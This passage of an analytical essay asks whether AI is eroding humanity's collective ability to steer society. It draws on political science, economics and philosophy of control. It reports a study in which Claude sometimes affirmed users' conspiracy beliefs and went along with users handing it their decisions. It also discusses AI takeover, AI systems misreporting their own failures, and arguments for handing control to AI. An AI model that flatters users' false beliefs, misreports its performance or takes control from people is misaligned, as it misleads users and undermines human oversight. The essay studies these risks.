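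Scharpf's earlier research supports them. He compared how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany coped with the economic crisis after the 1973 oil shock. Austria kept both unemployment and inflation fairly low, while Britain did badly on both. Sweden protected jobs but had more inflation, and West Germany had less inflation but lost more jobs. Scharpf attributed much of the difference to how well each country's government, central bank and trade unions coordinated their policies. A comparison of four countries can't prove this, since they differed in other ways too, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that politics made no difference.

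Even Luhmann's theory leaves room for some steering. *Governing differentiation* uses the theory to interpret international standards, rankings and benchmarks as a way for politics to influence fields it can't command.

The reply by Mayntz and Scharpf refutes the claim that humans never had control. But if they are right, governments had some control over their economies and used it to make decisions that gave part of it away. A society can therefore lose steering capacity through a series of deliberate choices, and European countries had already lost some before capable AI existed.

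### Drift and competition

Culture is harder to steer than an economy because no institution manages it as a central bank helps manage an economy. In essays such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson argues that culture is now drifting in harmful directions. In the past, he says, the world had many small cultures, and those with bad customs tended to starve, shrink or lose wars. Over the last few centuries, most of them have merged into a few very large ones, life has become safer and customs have begun to change faster. Hanson expects harmful customs to accumulate because so little now eliminates them. His main example is the fall in birth rates.

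South Korean governments have spent more than 200 billion dollars since 2006 trying to reverse the fall in births, but the birth rate still dropped to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. Individual Koreans may well have more control over their family lives than their grandparents did. A population can lack control over a trend even if everyone in it chooses freely.

Smoking is a counterexample. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and less than 12% did in 2022, after decades of health warnings, taxes and bans. Smoking was a custom with a powerful industry behind it, and governments and campaigners changed it on purpose. Hanson's argument works better as a warning about large, slow changes in values than as proof that nobody can influence culture. David Duvenaud makes a similar point in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that the world may be close to having a single global culture but nobody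 is steering it.

Competition limits people's choices too. Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), argues that states and companies that adopt more effective technologies tend to defeat or outsell those that don't. Societies may therefore end up with a technology that few of their members wanted. He expects this pressure to be strongest where military or economic competition is intense, and easiest to see over long periods and large areas. Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most foreign trade for more than two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and by the 1870s a new government was rapidly importing Western industry and weapons.

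Duvenaud applies the same reasoning to democracy. He told Wiblin that states gave their citizens education and political power because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies, not because of moral progress. If he is right, ordinary people owe much of their influence to competition, and they could lose it when competition starts to favour something else.

But people can have real power even if they got it for unflattering reasons. People who got the vote because the state needed soldiers could still use it to get pensions. Competition also leaves many choices open. Sweden collects roughly 40% of its national income in taxes and the United States roughly 25%. Their voters have been able to choose very different amounts of public spending, and both countries are rich and secure.

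### What the ozone treaty required

The agreement to ban CFCs shows that people can sometimes steer on a global scale. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it restricts. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

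Several things made this easier than usual. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, thought it could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. Climate change has few of these advantages. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen more than 60%.

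Humanity's control over its future has therefore been real but uneven. It phased out CFCs and eradicated smallpox, with the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating against smallpox during the Cold War. It has so far been much worse at reducing its use of fossil fuels. There was never one overall level of control from which to measure a fall, so the question is whether AI reduces humanity's control over particular features of society.

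### Does government do what the public wants?

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often people get their way, because they became famous by succeeding. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used a more systematic sample in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), collecting 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among affluent people, defined as those at the 90th percentile of income. They also scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, then checked whether the government had made each change within four years.

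The table shows how strongly each set of preferences predicted the outcome. A figure of zero would mean no relationship.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| **People with middle incomes** | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| **Affluent people** | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| **Interest groups** | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The relationship between policy and the wishes of middle-income people almost vanished when Gilens and Page accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups. By contrast, the government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported and about 45% of those that four in five supported. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy.

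Critics soon disputed this. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their effects on policy. Omar Bashir tested the statistical model on simulated data in 2015 and found that it could badly underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Peter Enns pointed out that same year that the policies most popular with the middle also tend to be the most popular with the affluent, even when the two groups' levels of support differ. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle.

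Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, looked only at proposals on which a majority of the affluent disagreed with a majority of the middle. They found 185, about a tenth of the total. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%, a gap too small to suggest an oligarchy. But this method counts a proposal with 51% support in one group and 49% in the other as a disagreement, and such a proposal is a weak test of who has more influence. Gilens had earlier found that when the two groups' support differed by at least ten percentage points, policy followed the affluent and not the middle.

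Given this dispute, the public's influence could be anywhere from slight to moderate. Even the affluent weren't reliably in control, because all three sets of preferences together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The surveys covered only proposals that somebody had thought worth asking about, so they provide little evidence about ideas that never reached the public. The data end in 2002, too early to show anything about AI.

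### Agreement without influence

People can get what they want from a government without influencing it. Suppose middle-income and rich citizens agree on 90 of 100 proposals, and the government always does what the rich want. Middle-income citizens get their way 90% of the time, but they would have got the same policies if they had stayed silent. Gilens and Page call this democracy by coincidence.

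It also makes trends hard to interpret. If the two groups came to agree on only 60 proposals, the middle would get their way 60% of the time and would appear to have lost a third of their influence, even though they had none to begin with. Agreement between opinion and policy can also rise because voters often adopt the views of politicians they already like.

To find out whether people have influence, researchers need a case in which voters' power or politicians' knowledge changed for some unrelated reason. Brazil provided one when it introduced electronic voting in the 1990s. Paper ballots had been hard to fill in for people who couldn't read well, and officials had to discard many of them. The new machines showed photographs of the candidates, so more poor people's votes counted. In 1998 only the larger municipalities had the machines, so the economist Thomas Fujiwara could compare places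 with more and less electronic voting. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), he found that the machines led to more public spending on health care, which poorer Brazilians depend on, and that fewer of their babies were born underweight.

In a smaller experiment in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Both studies are good evidence that ordinary people can influence governments, at least on some matters, but neither measures how much influence they have over a whole society.

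Public influence has also fallen recently because many countries have become less democratic. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. Much of the increase over the previous decade comes from V-Dem's decision to reclassify India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, and some scholars dispute that decision. Presidents and ruling parties caused most of the decline in democracy by weakening courts, newspapers and elections. Anyone who wants to show that AI reduces people's control over the state will have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of what these leaders did.

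### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives. It is based on an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

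They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

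The table gives the rates, partly from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential.

| Type of distortion | A severe case | How often severe potential occurred | How often the conversation showed signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
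| **Value judgements** | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| **Actions** | The user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users had usually asked for this kind of help. Anthropic describes them as giving up control voluntarily, with Claude going along with it.

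The rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Cases of actual distortion are probably undercounted, since a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As the models got better at ordinary tasks, users may have had fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the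 rated conversations. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse.

These findings provide very little evidence about whether humanity can still steer society, mainly because of how Sharma and colleagues define empowerment. They count people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it, and they explicitly allow that a prisoner could qualify. By the same definition, the residents of a country owned by twelve people could be empowered if they understood their position and responded to it authentically. A whole population could therefore lose its vote without changing any of the rates in the table.

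They treat lost skills in a similar way. They don't count it as disempowering when someone who relies on GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars, because the person can still get where they want to go. That makes sense for a traveller, but a health service whose staff have forgotten how to admit patients without AI has lost some of its ability to change how it operates, even if every employee is well informed and acts according to their values.

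The sample is also limited to single conversations with one company's product, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow people over time. They had no comparison group, so the study doesn't show whether Claude's users ended up more or less misinformed than they would have been without it. People also get bad relationship advice from friends and conspiracy theories from websites.

Individual distortions wouldn't necessarily add up to a loss of collective control. If a thousand people each became convinced of a different conspiracy, their votes might roughly cancel out. But a slight push in one direction across millions of conversations could swing an election, even if each conversation looked harmless to a classifier. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual distortions could also affect society if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that no longer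 reflects human values. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

### Income, government and text

Labour's share of income is the most established indicator of how much the economy depends on workers. In the US nonfarm business sector, workers received about 63% of output in 2000, 57% in 2016 and 54% in late 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at 52.4% in 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004.

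Most of the American fall in workers' share of income came before useful chatbots existed. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, but still disagree about how much each matters. The income that workers lose goes mostly to shareholders and other owners, who are human, rather than to AI systems. The fall is therefore evidence that workers may have less bargaining power, but not that humans as a whole have less control.

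Governments are using AI more. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, and the count gives equal weight to a tool that sorts emails and one that helps decide who gets a disability payment. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. They might be repeating the AI's opinions or only saving time.

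AI also writes a growing share of what people read. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024, statistical traces of AI appeared in about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies, about 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. These estimates probably miss AI text that people had edited heavily. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI was generating about half of new articles on the web. But it also found that humans wrote roughly 86% of the articles in Google's search results, so AI's share of what people read may be much smaller than its share of what is published.

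The complaints show why these figures are ambiguous. If AI helps someone with poor English get their money back from a bank, it has given them influence. But if a regulator receives so many fluent complaints that it uses another AI to read and answer them, the customer's letter may count for less than before. Both would raise the same indicator. The same problem applies to any measure of how much people use AI on *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state.

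### What would count as showing a decline?

Jan Kulveit, Deger Turan (who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus) and others have been working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that the aim is to turn vague claims about lost influence into precise questions that experts and forecasters can answer. This requires defining what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it. The index doesn't appear to have any published results yet.

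Duvenaud acknowledged how difficult this is. He had suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a sharp fall might mean people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting in person. But it might also mean public health had improved. He thought measurements of humans' share of national income could be manipulated, because "weird AI-human hybrids" might fight for the right to count as human.

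Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Metaculus predictions that total US employment could fall by 2035, with particular pressure on people early in their careers. These predictions differ sharply from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. If the forecasters are right, workers will lose some of the influence that comes from being needed. But the forecasts cover only employment, and concluding that humans would also lose control of society requires a further argument.

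To establish that steering capacity has declined, someone would have to show that a particular group could once make a particular change without unbearable sacrifice, that it no longer can, and that AI is responsible. Nobody appears to have done this for any country. The loss of collective control to AI is therefore a prediction, supported by a plausible mechanism and some early signs that people are delegating more. To test this prediction, Moon and Boudreaux propose recording the human share of decisive coalitions over time and checking whether organisations could restore human decision-making if they had to.

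The lack of evidence so far that human influence is falling is only mildly reassuring, since hardly anyone has been measuring it. Duvenaud compares people in a comfortable, AI-run society to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as further proof that the farmer is on its side. Experiments would be more informative than measuring people's satisfaction. Researchers could repeat the New Mexico study every few years in legislatures that are adopting AI at different speeds. If telling legislators what their voters wanted gradually stopped changing how they voted, and this happened fastest where AI did most of the work, that would be evidence of a decline.

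## If humans would steer badly, does it matter that they cannot steer?

Suppose AI systems that nobody can override run a country so well that hardly any children die, nobody is poor and people spend their days as they like. In a neighbouring country, voters control every AI system and can change any law at the next election, but for two hundred years they have elected governments that work prisoners to death in mines. On the control-based definition, the first country is misaligned and the second isn't. Yet almost anyone who had to be born in one of them, without knowing who they would be, would choose the first.

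A defender of the definition can answer that the second country is cruel but not misaligned, because "misaligned" means only that people can't change course. But people use the definition to decide what to prevent. A government that cared only about avoiding structural misalignment could turn the first country into the second and count that as an improvement.

In April 2024, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, made a similar complaint about the word "disempowerment" in a philosophy paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He said the paper's definition covered both a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income but live very well and a much worse one. He thought the comfortable world was acceptable and more or less what would happen by default. He accused the paper of a motte-and-bailey, in which it established the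 modest claim that humans will lose power in some sense and then relied on the bolder claim that this would be bad. The control-based definition makes the same mistake easy, because "misaligned" sounds like a criticism. Anyone who uses the definition needs a separate argument that losing control is bad.

### The decline of the aristocracy

Commenting on the gradual disempowerment paper in January 2025, Barnett compared humanity with the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats' share of wealth and influence shrank, but he said people generally don't regret this, because the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and because most other people gained. AI systems with goals of their own could likewise grow more powerful through peaceful trade while humans lived as well as before. If AI systems have interests that matter morally,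 their gains count too.

The history mostly supports him. According to a Macmillan textbook, British aristocrats suffered little materially from industrialisation, though they declined as a class. Around 1850, a few thousand families still owned most of Britain's farmland, and the growing towns needed the food it produced. But David Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Both accounts may be right about different decades. Cheap American grain pushed down British farm rents from the late 1870s, and governments that depended on urban voters didn't bring back the tariffs that had once protected landowners. The aristocrats' relative decline therefore began long before their incomes fell, so the decades in which they stayed comfortable are less reassuring.

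The comparison is also a weaker objection to the control-based definition than it first appears. The aristocrats lost power to other humans, and most British adults had gained the vote by 1918. If the definition requires that a majority be able to steer, Britain improved by that standard. The rise of AI would resemble this only if AI systems belonged among those who should steer. Barnett comes close to this view in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He calls the preference for human over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view, and would give AI systems some control of the future even if they didn't share his values, just as he would give it to human children. Someone who agrees with him should object to the word "human" in the definition, but can still accept that the members of a society should be able to steer it.

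Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that humans could live off land, businesses and investments they owned, as retired people do. He pointed out that every individual is already powerless against the rest of society, but that the law still protects them. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He also thought AI systems would end up owning everything if they earned better returns on capital than humans did.

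In Barnett's peaceful future, humans would depend on laws they could neither enforce nor amend, and his argument gives only limited reason to expect those laws to last. Protecting pensions has plenty of support because retired people can vote and most workers expect to retire, but no AI system will expect to become human. AI systems might still respect human property because they want secure property themselves and don't want to set a bad precedent. However, the law can protect one group's property and not another's. Colonial courts, for example, enforced contracts between settlers for land that colonial governments had taken from Indigenous people.

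### The case for handing over

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that failing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI might do better in every respect. The post accepts that people may come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk, and asks readers to imagine letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, it doesn't matter who makes decisions as long as they are good for humans or are what humans would have wanted.

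The post also suggests that handing over decisions could increase people's effective control. This is plausible, since a government that can stop an epidemic only with AI's help has gained an ability. Under the control-based definition, the handover is a problem only if it is permanent, because a government that can take its decisions back has only delegated them.

There are two good reasons to consider a permanent handover of control to AI. One is that people might take control back at the wrong moment. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car on a highway to stop, and the car obeys at once and causes a crash. The other reason is that rivals may be unable to trust each other's promises, and a promise that either side could cancel the next morning wouldn't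 end an arms race. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines a world in which countries could make strong commitments only by giving AI full military power.

Neither problem requires humans to give up control for good. The car could find a safe place before it stopped. Governments have done something similar with interest rates. Politicians are tempted to cut them before elections, so many countries have handed the decision to independent central banks. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no noticeably worse growth. Parliaments can usually still change a central bank's powers, but only by passing a new law. In the arms race, the two governments could build the AI to obey only orders they gave jointly. Neither could then back out alone, but humans could still end the arrangement.

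The case for handing over control also depends on the AI being aligned, and the post asks for strong evidence of this. In a reply to the post, Jan Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems served the state as a whole, he expected officials to end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president, the country would become a dictatorship. The comparison with a ten-year-old has a similar weakness, because courts can take a child away from bad parents and the child eventually grows up, whereas people who had permanently handed over control would have no such protection.

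Another participant in the discussion hoped that AI systems would persuade humanity to give up power only if that was the right choice. French aristocrats read Voltaire's attacks on their privileges, and the participant thinks Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right. But in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Humanity's agreement to give up power would therefore be weak evidence that doing so was wise, particularly if AI systems had made most of the arguments.

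### Is control always good?

Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what. Many philosophers think self-control is good in itself, and Kant called it part of a person's inner worth. But controlling another adult is bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If an AI system works as an extension of its user, Nyholm thinks controlling it may be a kind of self-control, and so good in itself. If an AI system were a person, controlling it would be wrong, while losing control of it could be dangerous. He calls this a control dilemma, though he doubts that robots will become persons.

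Nyholm's question raises a problem for collective steering. If 60% of a country votes to ban something the other 40% enjoy, the country is controlling itself in one sense, but the majority is also controlling the minority. So even an ideal democracy involves some of the kind of control that Nyholm considers bad. And if millions of AI systems turned out to be persons, a society that kept them all under human command would count as aligned under the control-based definition while resembling a society of slave owners.

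Nyholm also treats control as having several aspects, which are whether a thing follows someone's wishes and whether that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. The well-run country follows its residents' wishes, and they may also understand it and be able to monitor it. On his account, they have lost much of their control but not all of it, because getting what they want is part of control. Steering capacity leaves out whether people get what they want and depends mostly on whether they can intervene and change or stop things.

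### Steering as a way to correct mistakes

The most common reply to the bad-steering objection is that people need to be able to steer in case something goes wrong. The well-run country may serve its residents well today, but they can do nothing if its systems start to fail. This is Popper's case for democracy again, and it doesn't require voters to be wise.

The reply is a good one, but it makes the loss of steering a risk factor, like high blood pressure. Doctors treat high blood pressure because it makes strokes more likely, but a patient who has it may never have a stroke. Similarly, the well-run country is at greater risk of a lasting disaster, but nothing has failed yet. How much the risk matters depends on how likely the systems are to go wrong and how reliably humans would correct them.

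People can also use their control to make things worse. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after it had made organised crime rich. Correcting the mistake required the same ability to change course that Americans had used to make it. If a population made such mistakes often enough, losing the ability to steer might make it safer.

If AI systems corrected their own mistakes better than humans could, this reply would give no reason to keep humans in control. The best answer is that a system can look for mistakes in how it pursues its goals but has little reason to question the goals themselves. As Soares and colleagues pointed out, it will usually achieve more of a mistaken goal by keeping it. A human check is valuable because it comes from outside the system. But humans can be mistaken about goals too, and the voters with the prison mines have failed to notice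 their mistake for two centuries.

### Is self-government valuable in itself?

Suppose two societies have identical laws, incomes and health, and nothing will ever go wrong in either. People chose the laws in the first society, while AI systems imposed them in the second, where nobody can change them. Someone who thinks the second society still lacks something believes that self-government is valuable in itself.

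The philosopher Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that people should choose whichever form of government produces the best results over time. In his view, a vote gives its holder a little power over other people's lives, and nobody has a right to such power just because they want it. He accepts that democracy is usually justified, because it tends to work better than the alternatives. If AI systems reliably protected people's rights better than voters did, his argument would seem to support letting them govern.

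Niko Kolodny disagrees in *Rule Over None* (2014). He argues that people have a claim not to be the social inferiors of others, and that democracy helps to satisfy it by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions. This is a strong objection to the country with twelve owners, because its residents are plainly the owners' social inferiors. It is a much weaker objection to the well-run country, where people have an equal opportunity to influence decisions because nobody has any. Kolodny's argument would apply there only if being ruled by AI made people inferior in the way that being ruled by other people does, and it isn't obvious that AI rule would do this if the systems had no social standing.

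Jeremy Waldron's argument in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) fits the AI case better. People disagree about what justice requires, including which rights people have. Waldron thinks that respecting people as rights-holders means recognising that they can think about such questions, and so giving each of them a say. An AI that settled every question of justice alone would treat the residents' views as irrelevant even if its answers were right. Nyholm mentions a related claim by Martha Nussbaum, who counts control over one's environment, including a right to take part in politics, among the capabilities that make up a dignified life.

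One difficulty for Waldron is that an insult normally comes from someone. If a few officials decided that everyone else was too foolish to vote, they would be showing contempt. In gradual disempowerment, though, people might lose their say without anyone deciding to exclude them, and the software making the decisions might have no opinion of them. A defender could reply that people would still have good reason to resent an arrangement in which their judgement counted for nothing. That seems right, though it's a weaker complaint than the one against the officials.

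Only this reply makes lost steering a failure in itself. But anyone who relies on it adopts a view about justice that serious philosophers such as Arneson reject, so the control-based definition is no longer neutral between standards. Something valuable in itself can also still be outweighed. Most supporters of self-government would accept one extra death a year to keep it, but many wouldn't accept a million. Their view supports saying that the well-run country has lost something important, but it doesn't show that the country is worse off overall than the one with the prison mines.

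### Who decides what counts as steering badly?

The claim that humans would steer badly assumes a standard of good steering, and somebody has to choose it. Duvenaud's estimates of the probability of doom show how much that choice matters. He puts the probability of doom by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. He expects competition to replace humans with beings that care about growth and little else. He says his estimate would fall to between 5% and 10% if he thought a future full of such beings was good. Both estimates are rough, but they rest on nearly the same forecast and differ because of the values used to judge it.

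An impartial standard could also favor other beings over humans. Duvenaud imagines a family living comfortably on an acre of land in a future where land and energy have become scarce. Others might consider this "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. If total welfare is the standard and such beings have good lives, the critics have a point. The argument that AI systems should steer because they would produce better outcomes may therefore not appeal to humans.

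This reply works well where people disagree, but not everything is in dispute. By almost any plausible standard, working prisoners to death is worse than not doing so. The view that humans should steer is also a value judgement, so the reply applies to it too. The reply moves the disagreement from what would be good to who should decide. That may be progress, since people often accept a procedure even when they dislike its results, but it doesn't remove the need to choose between values.

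Duvenaud thinks existing humans, or something like them, should decide what the future is for. He fears that competition will otherwise produce a future that nobody endorses. He argues that humanity would give up few good outcomes by keeping control. If people came to think that a world full of other beings would be wonderful, they could still create it. He would also find it surprising if the best possible future required everyone alive now to die.

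Wiblin replied that some things might be valuable whether or not anyone thinks so, in which case machines could create a good future that no human had endorsed. Duvenaud answered that this could happen in principle but would be an odd coincidence, because if humans died out, something else had probably gone badly wrong. He thinks what is good depends in some sense on what people have in their minds, which makes it natural that people should decide. Anyone who rejects that view needs another reason to trust human judgement, which the bad-steering objection calls into question.

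Duvenaud's answer also gives existing humans authority over everyone who comes later, including any AI systems with interests of their own. Existing humans might misuse that authority, and Duvenaud mentions Robin Hanson's worry that people could permanently fix a narrow set of values in place. His answer would also allow people to hand over control deliberately, whereas the plain control-based definition makes no exception for that. So he is objecting to losing control by accident, which is easier to defend than objecting to any loss of control.

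### Requiring both lost control and a worse outcome

Another option is to adopt a mixed definition that counts a society as misaligned only if its humans have lost their steering capacity and things will probably turn out worse as a result. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes, is a precedent. Besides human extinction, it covers events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential for desirable development, so it requires both permanence and a loss of value.

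| Society | Control-based | Standard-based | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well run, no human control, likely to stay that way** | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |
| **Well run, no human control, likely to get much worse** | Misaligned | Not misaligned yet | Misaligned |
| **Cruel, but voters could change it** | Not misaligned | Misaligned | Not misaligned |
| **Cruel, and nobody can change it** | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned, if human control would probably have helped |

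The mixed definition answers half of the objection. It no longer counts a benevolent society as misaligned just because nobody can redirect it. But it still doesn't count the country with the prison mines, because adding a condition can only exclude societies, not include new ones. A definition that required either lost control or bad outcomes would count that country, but it would also count the benevolent society again.

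A definition that depends on outcomes is also much harder to apply. An auditor can learn something about steering capacity by running drills, planting wrong recommendations or counting decisive coalitions, but these tests don't show whether outcomes will be worse. To judge that, the auditor also has to choose a baseline. Suppose people rate their lives at 7 out of 10 today, permanent AI rule would raise this to 8, and human steering would raise it to 9. AI rule would be better than the present but worse than human steering, and nobody could observe the 9 because human steering would not have happened.

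Differing values are an even bigger obstacle to applying the mixed definition. If it required at least a 50% chance of a much worse future, Duvenaud's first estimate would meet the requirement but his second wouldn't. Two auditors with different values could agree that humans had lost control, share every forecast and still reach opposite verdicts. Christiano's account of lost influence avoided this problem by leaving values out.

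The evidence about outcomes might also come from the AI systems being evaluated. If AI systems ran the hospitals, the statistical office and most of the news, they would supply much of the information people used to judge whether life was getting worse. A failing system could pass the test by reporting good results, even if nobody meant it to deceive.

A compromise is to count a society as misaligned once humans have lost control, unless there is strong evidence that it will continue to serve people well. Auditors could then raise the alarm using only what they can measure. Supporters of a handover would have to produce the kind of evidence that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for, and do so before the handover, because afterwards nobody could act on a bad result.

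## Does irreversibility justify treating lost control as a failure in itself?

A government can usually repeal a bad law, but a society that loses its ability to steer may never get it back. Defenders of the control-based definition can therefore argue against losing control without assuming that self-government is valuable in itself. People don't yet know what the best future would look like, or whether AI systems would bring it about, so they have a reason to avoid steps they can't reverse. Economists call the extra value of keeping later choices open "option value", and have worked out when it exists.

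### A forest and a ring road

Two papers from 1974 introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner can preserve or develop. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land now can decide again later, when she knows more about what it is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. In slightly simplified notation, an owner who waits can expect

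V = B + E[max(P, D)]

B is what the land yields in the meantime, P and D are the later benefits of preserving and developing it, and E stands for the expected value. An owner who ignores the chance to learn would calculate

V* = B + max(E[P], E[D])

Option value is V − V*. It is never negative, because choosing the better use in each case is at least as good as settling on one use for every case. This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk and cares only about averages.

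In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) applied similar reasoning to a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with the average benefit make irreversible decisions too often.

Fisher stresses that waiting is valuable only because the owner learns something she can still act on. Even when she can learn and act, option value may be small. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary considerations, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing accounted for over three-quarters of what they would pay.

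### From forests to the future of humanity

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He argued that if people are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly", which is close to steering capacity. He concluded that humanity should prevent existential catastrophes, including those that would not cause extinction.

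The philosopher Toby Ord centred his definition of existential risk on lost options in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security* quotes his definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that this potential could also disappear without extinction, in "a world in chains" under totalitarian rule. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what to do with its future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill similarly recommends keeping options open while people learn more about what is valuable.

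On this view, the residents of a managed utopia have lost something even if their lives never get worse, because they can no longer choose any other future they might have preferred. Kulveit and colleagues reason this way in their preprint when they write that an economy directed mostly by AI would be an "enormous loss of human potential" even if the quality of life didn't fall below today's.

But preserving potential doesn't necessarily require human control. Bostrom's definition refers to the potential of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI systems. If such systems took over, kept learning and changed course whenever they found a better aim, humans would have lost their options but the future would still be open. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that an AI takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation behind it, so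 anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Option value is a reason for somebody to keep the ability to change course, but it is a reason for humans to keep it only if they would use it better than AI systems would, or if human choices matter more.

### An offer to hand over control

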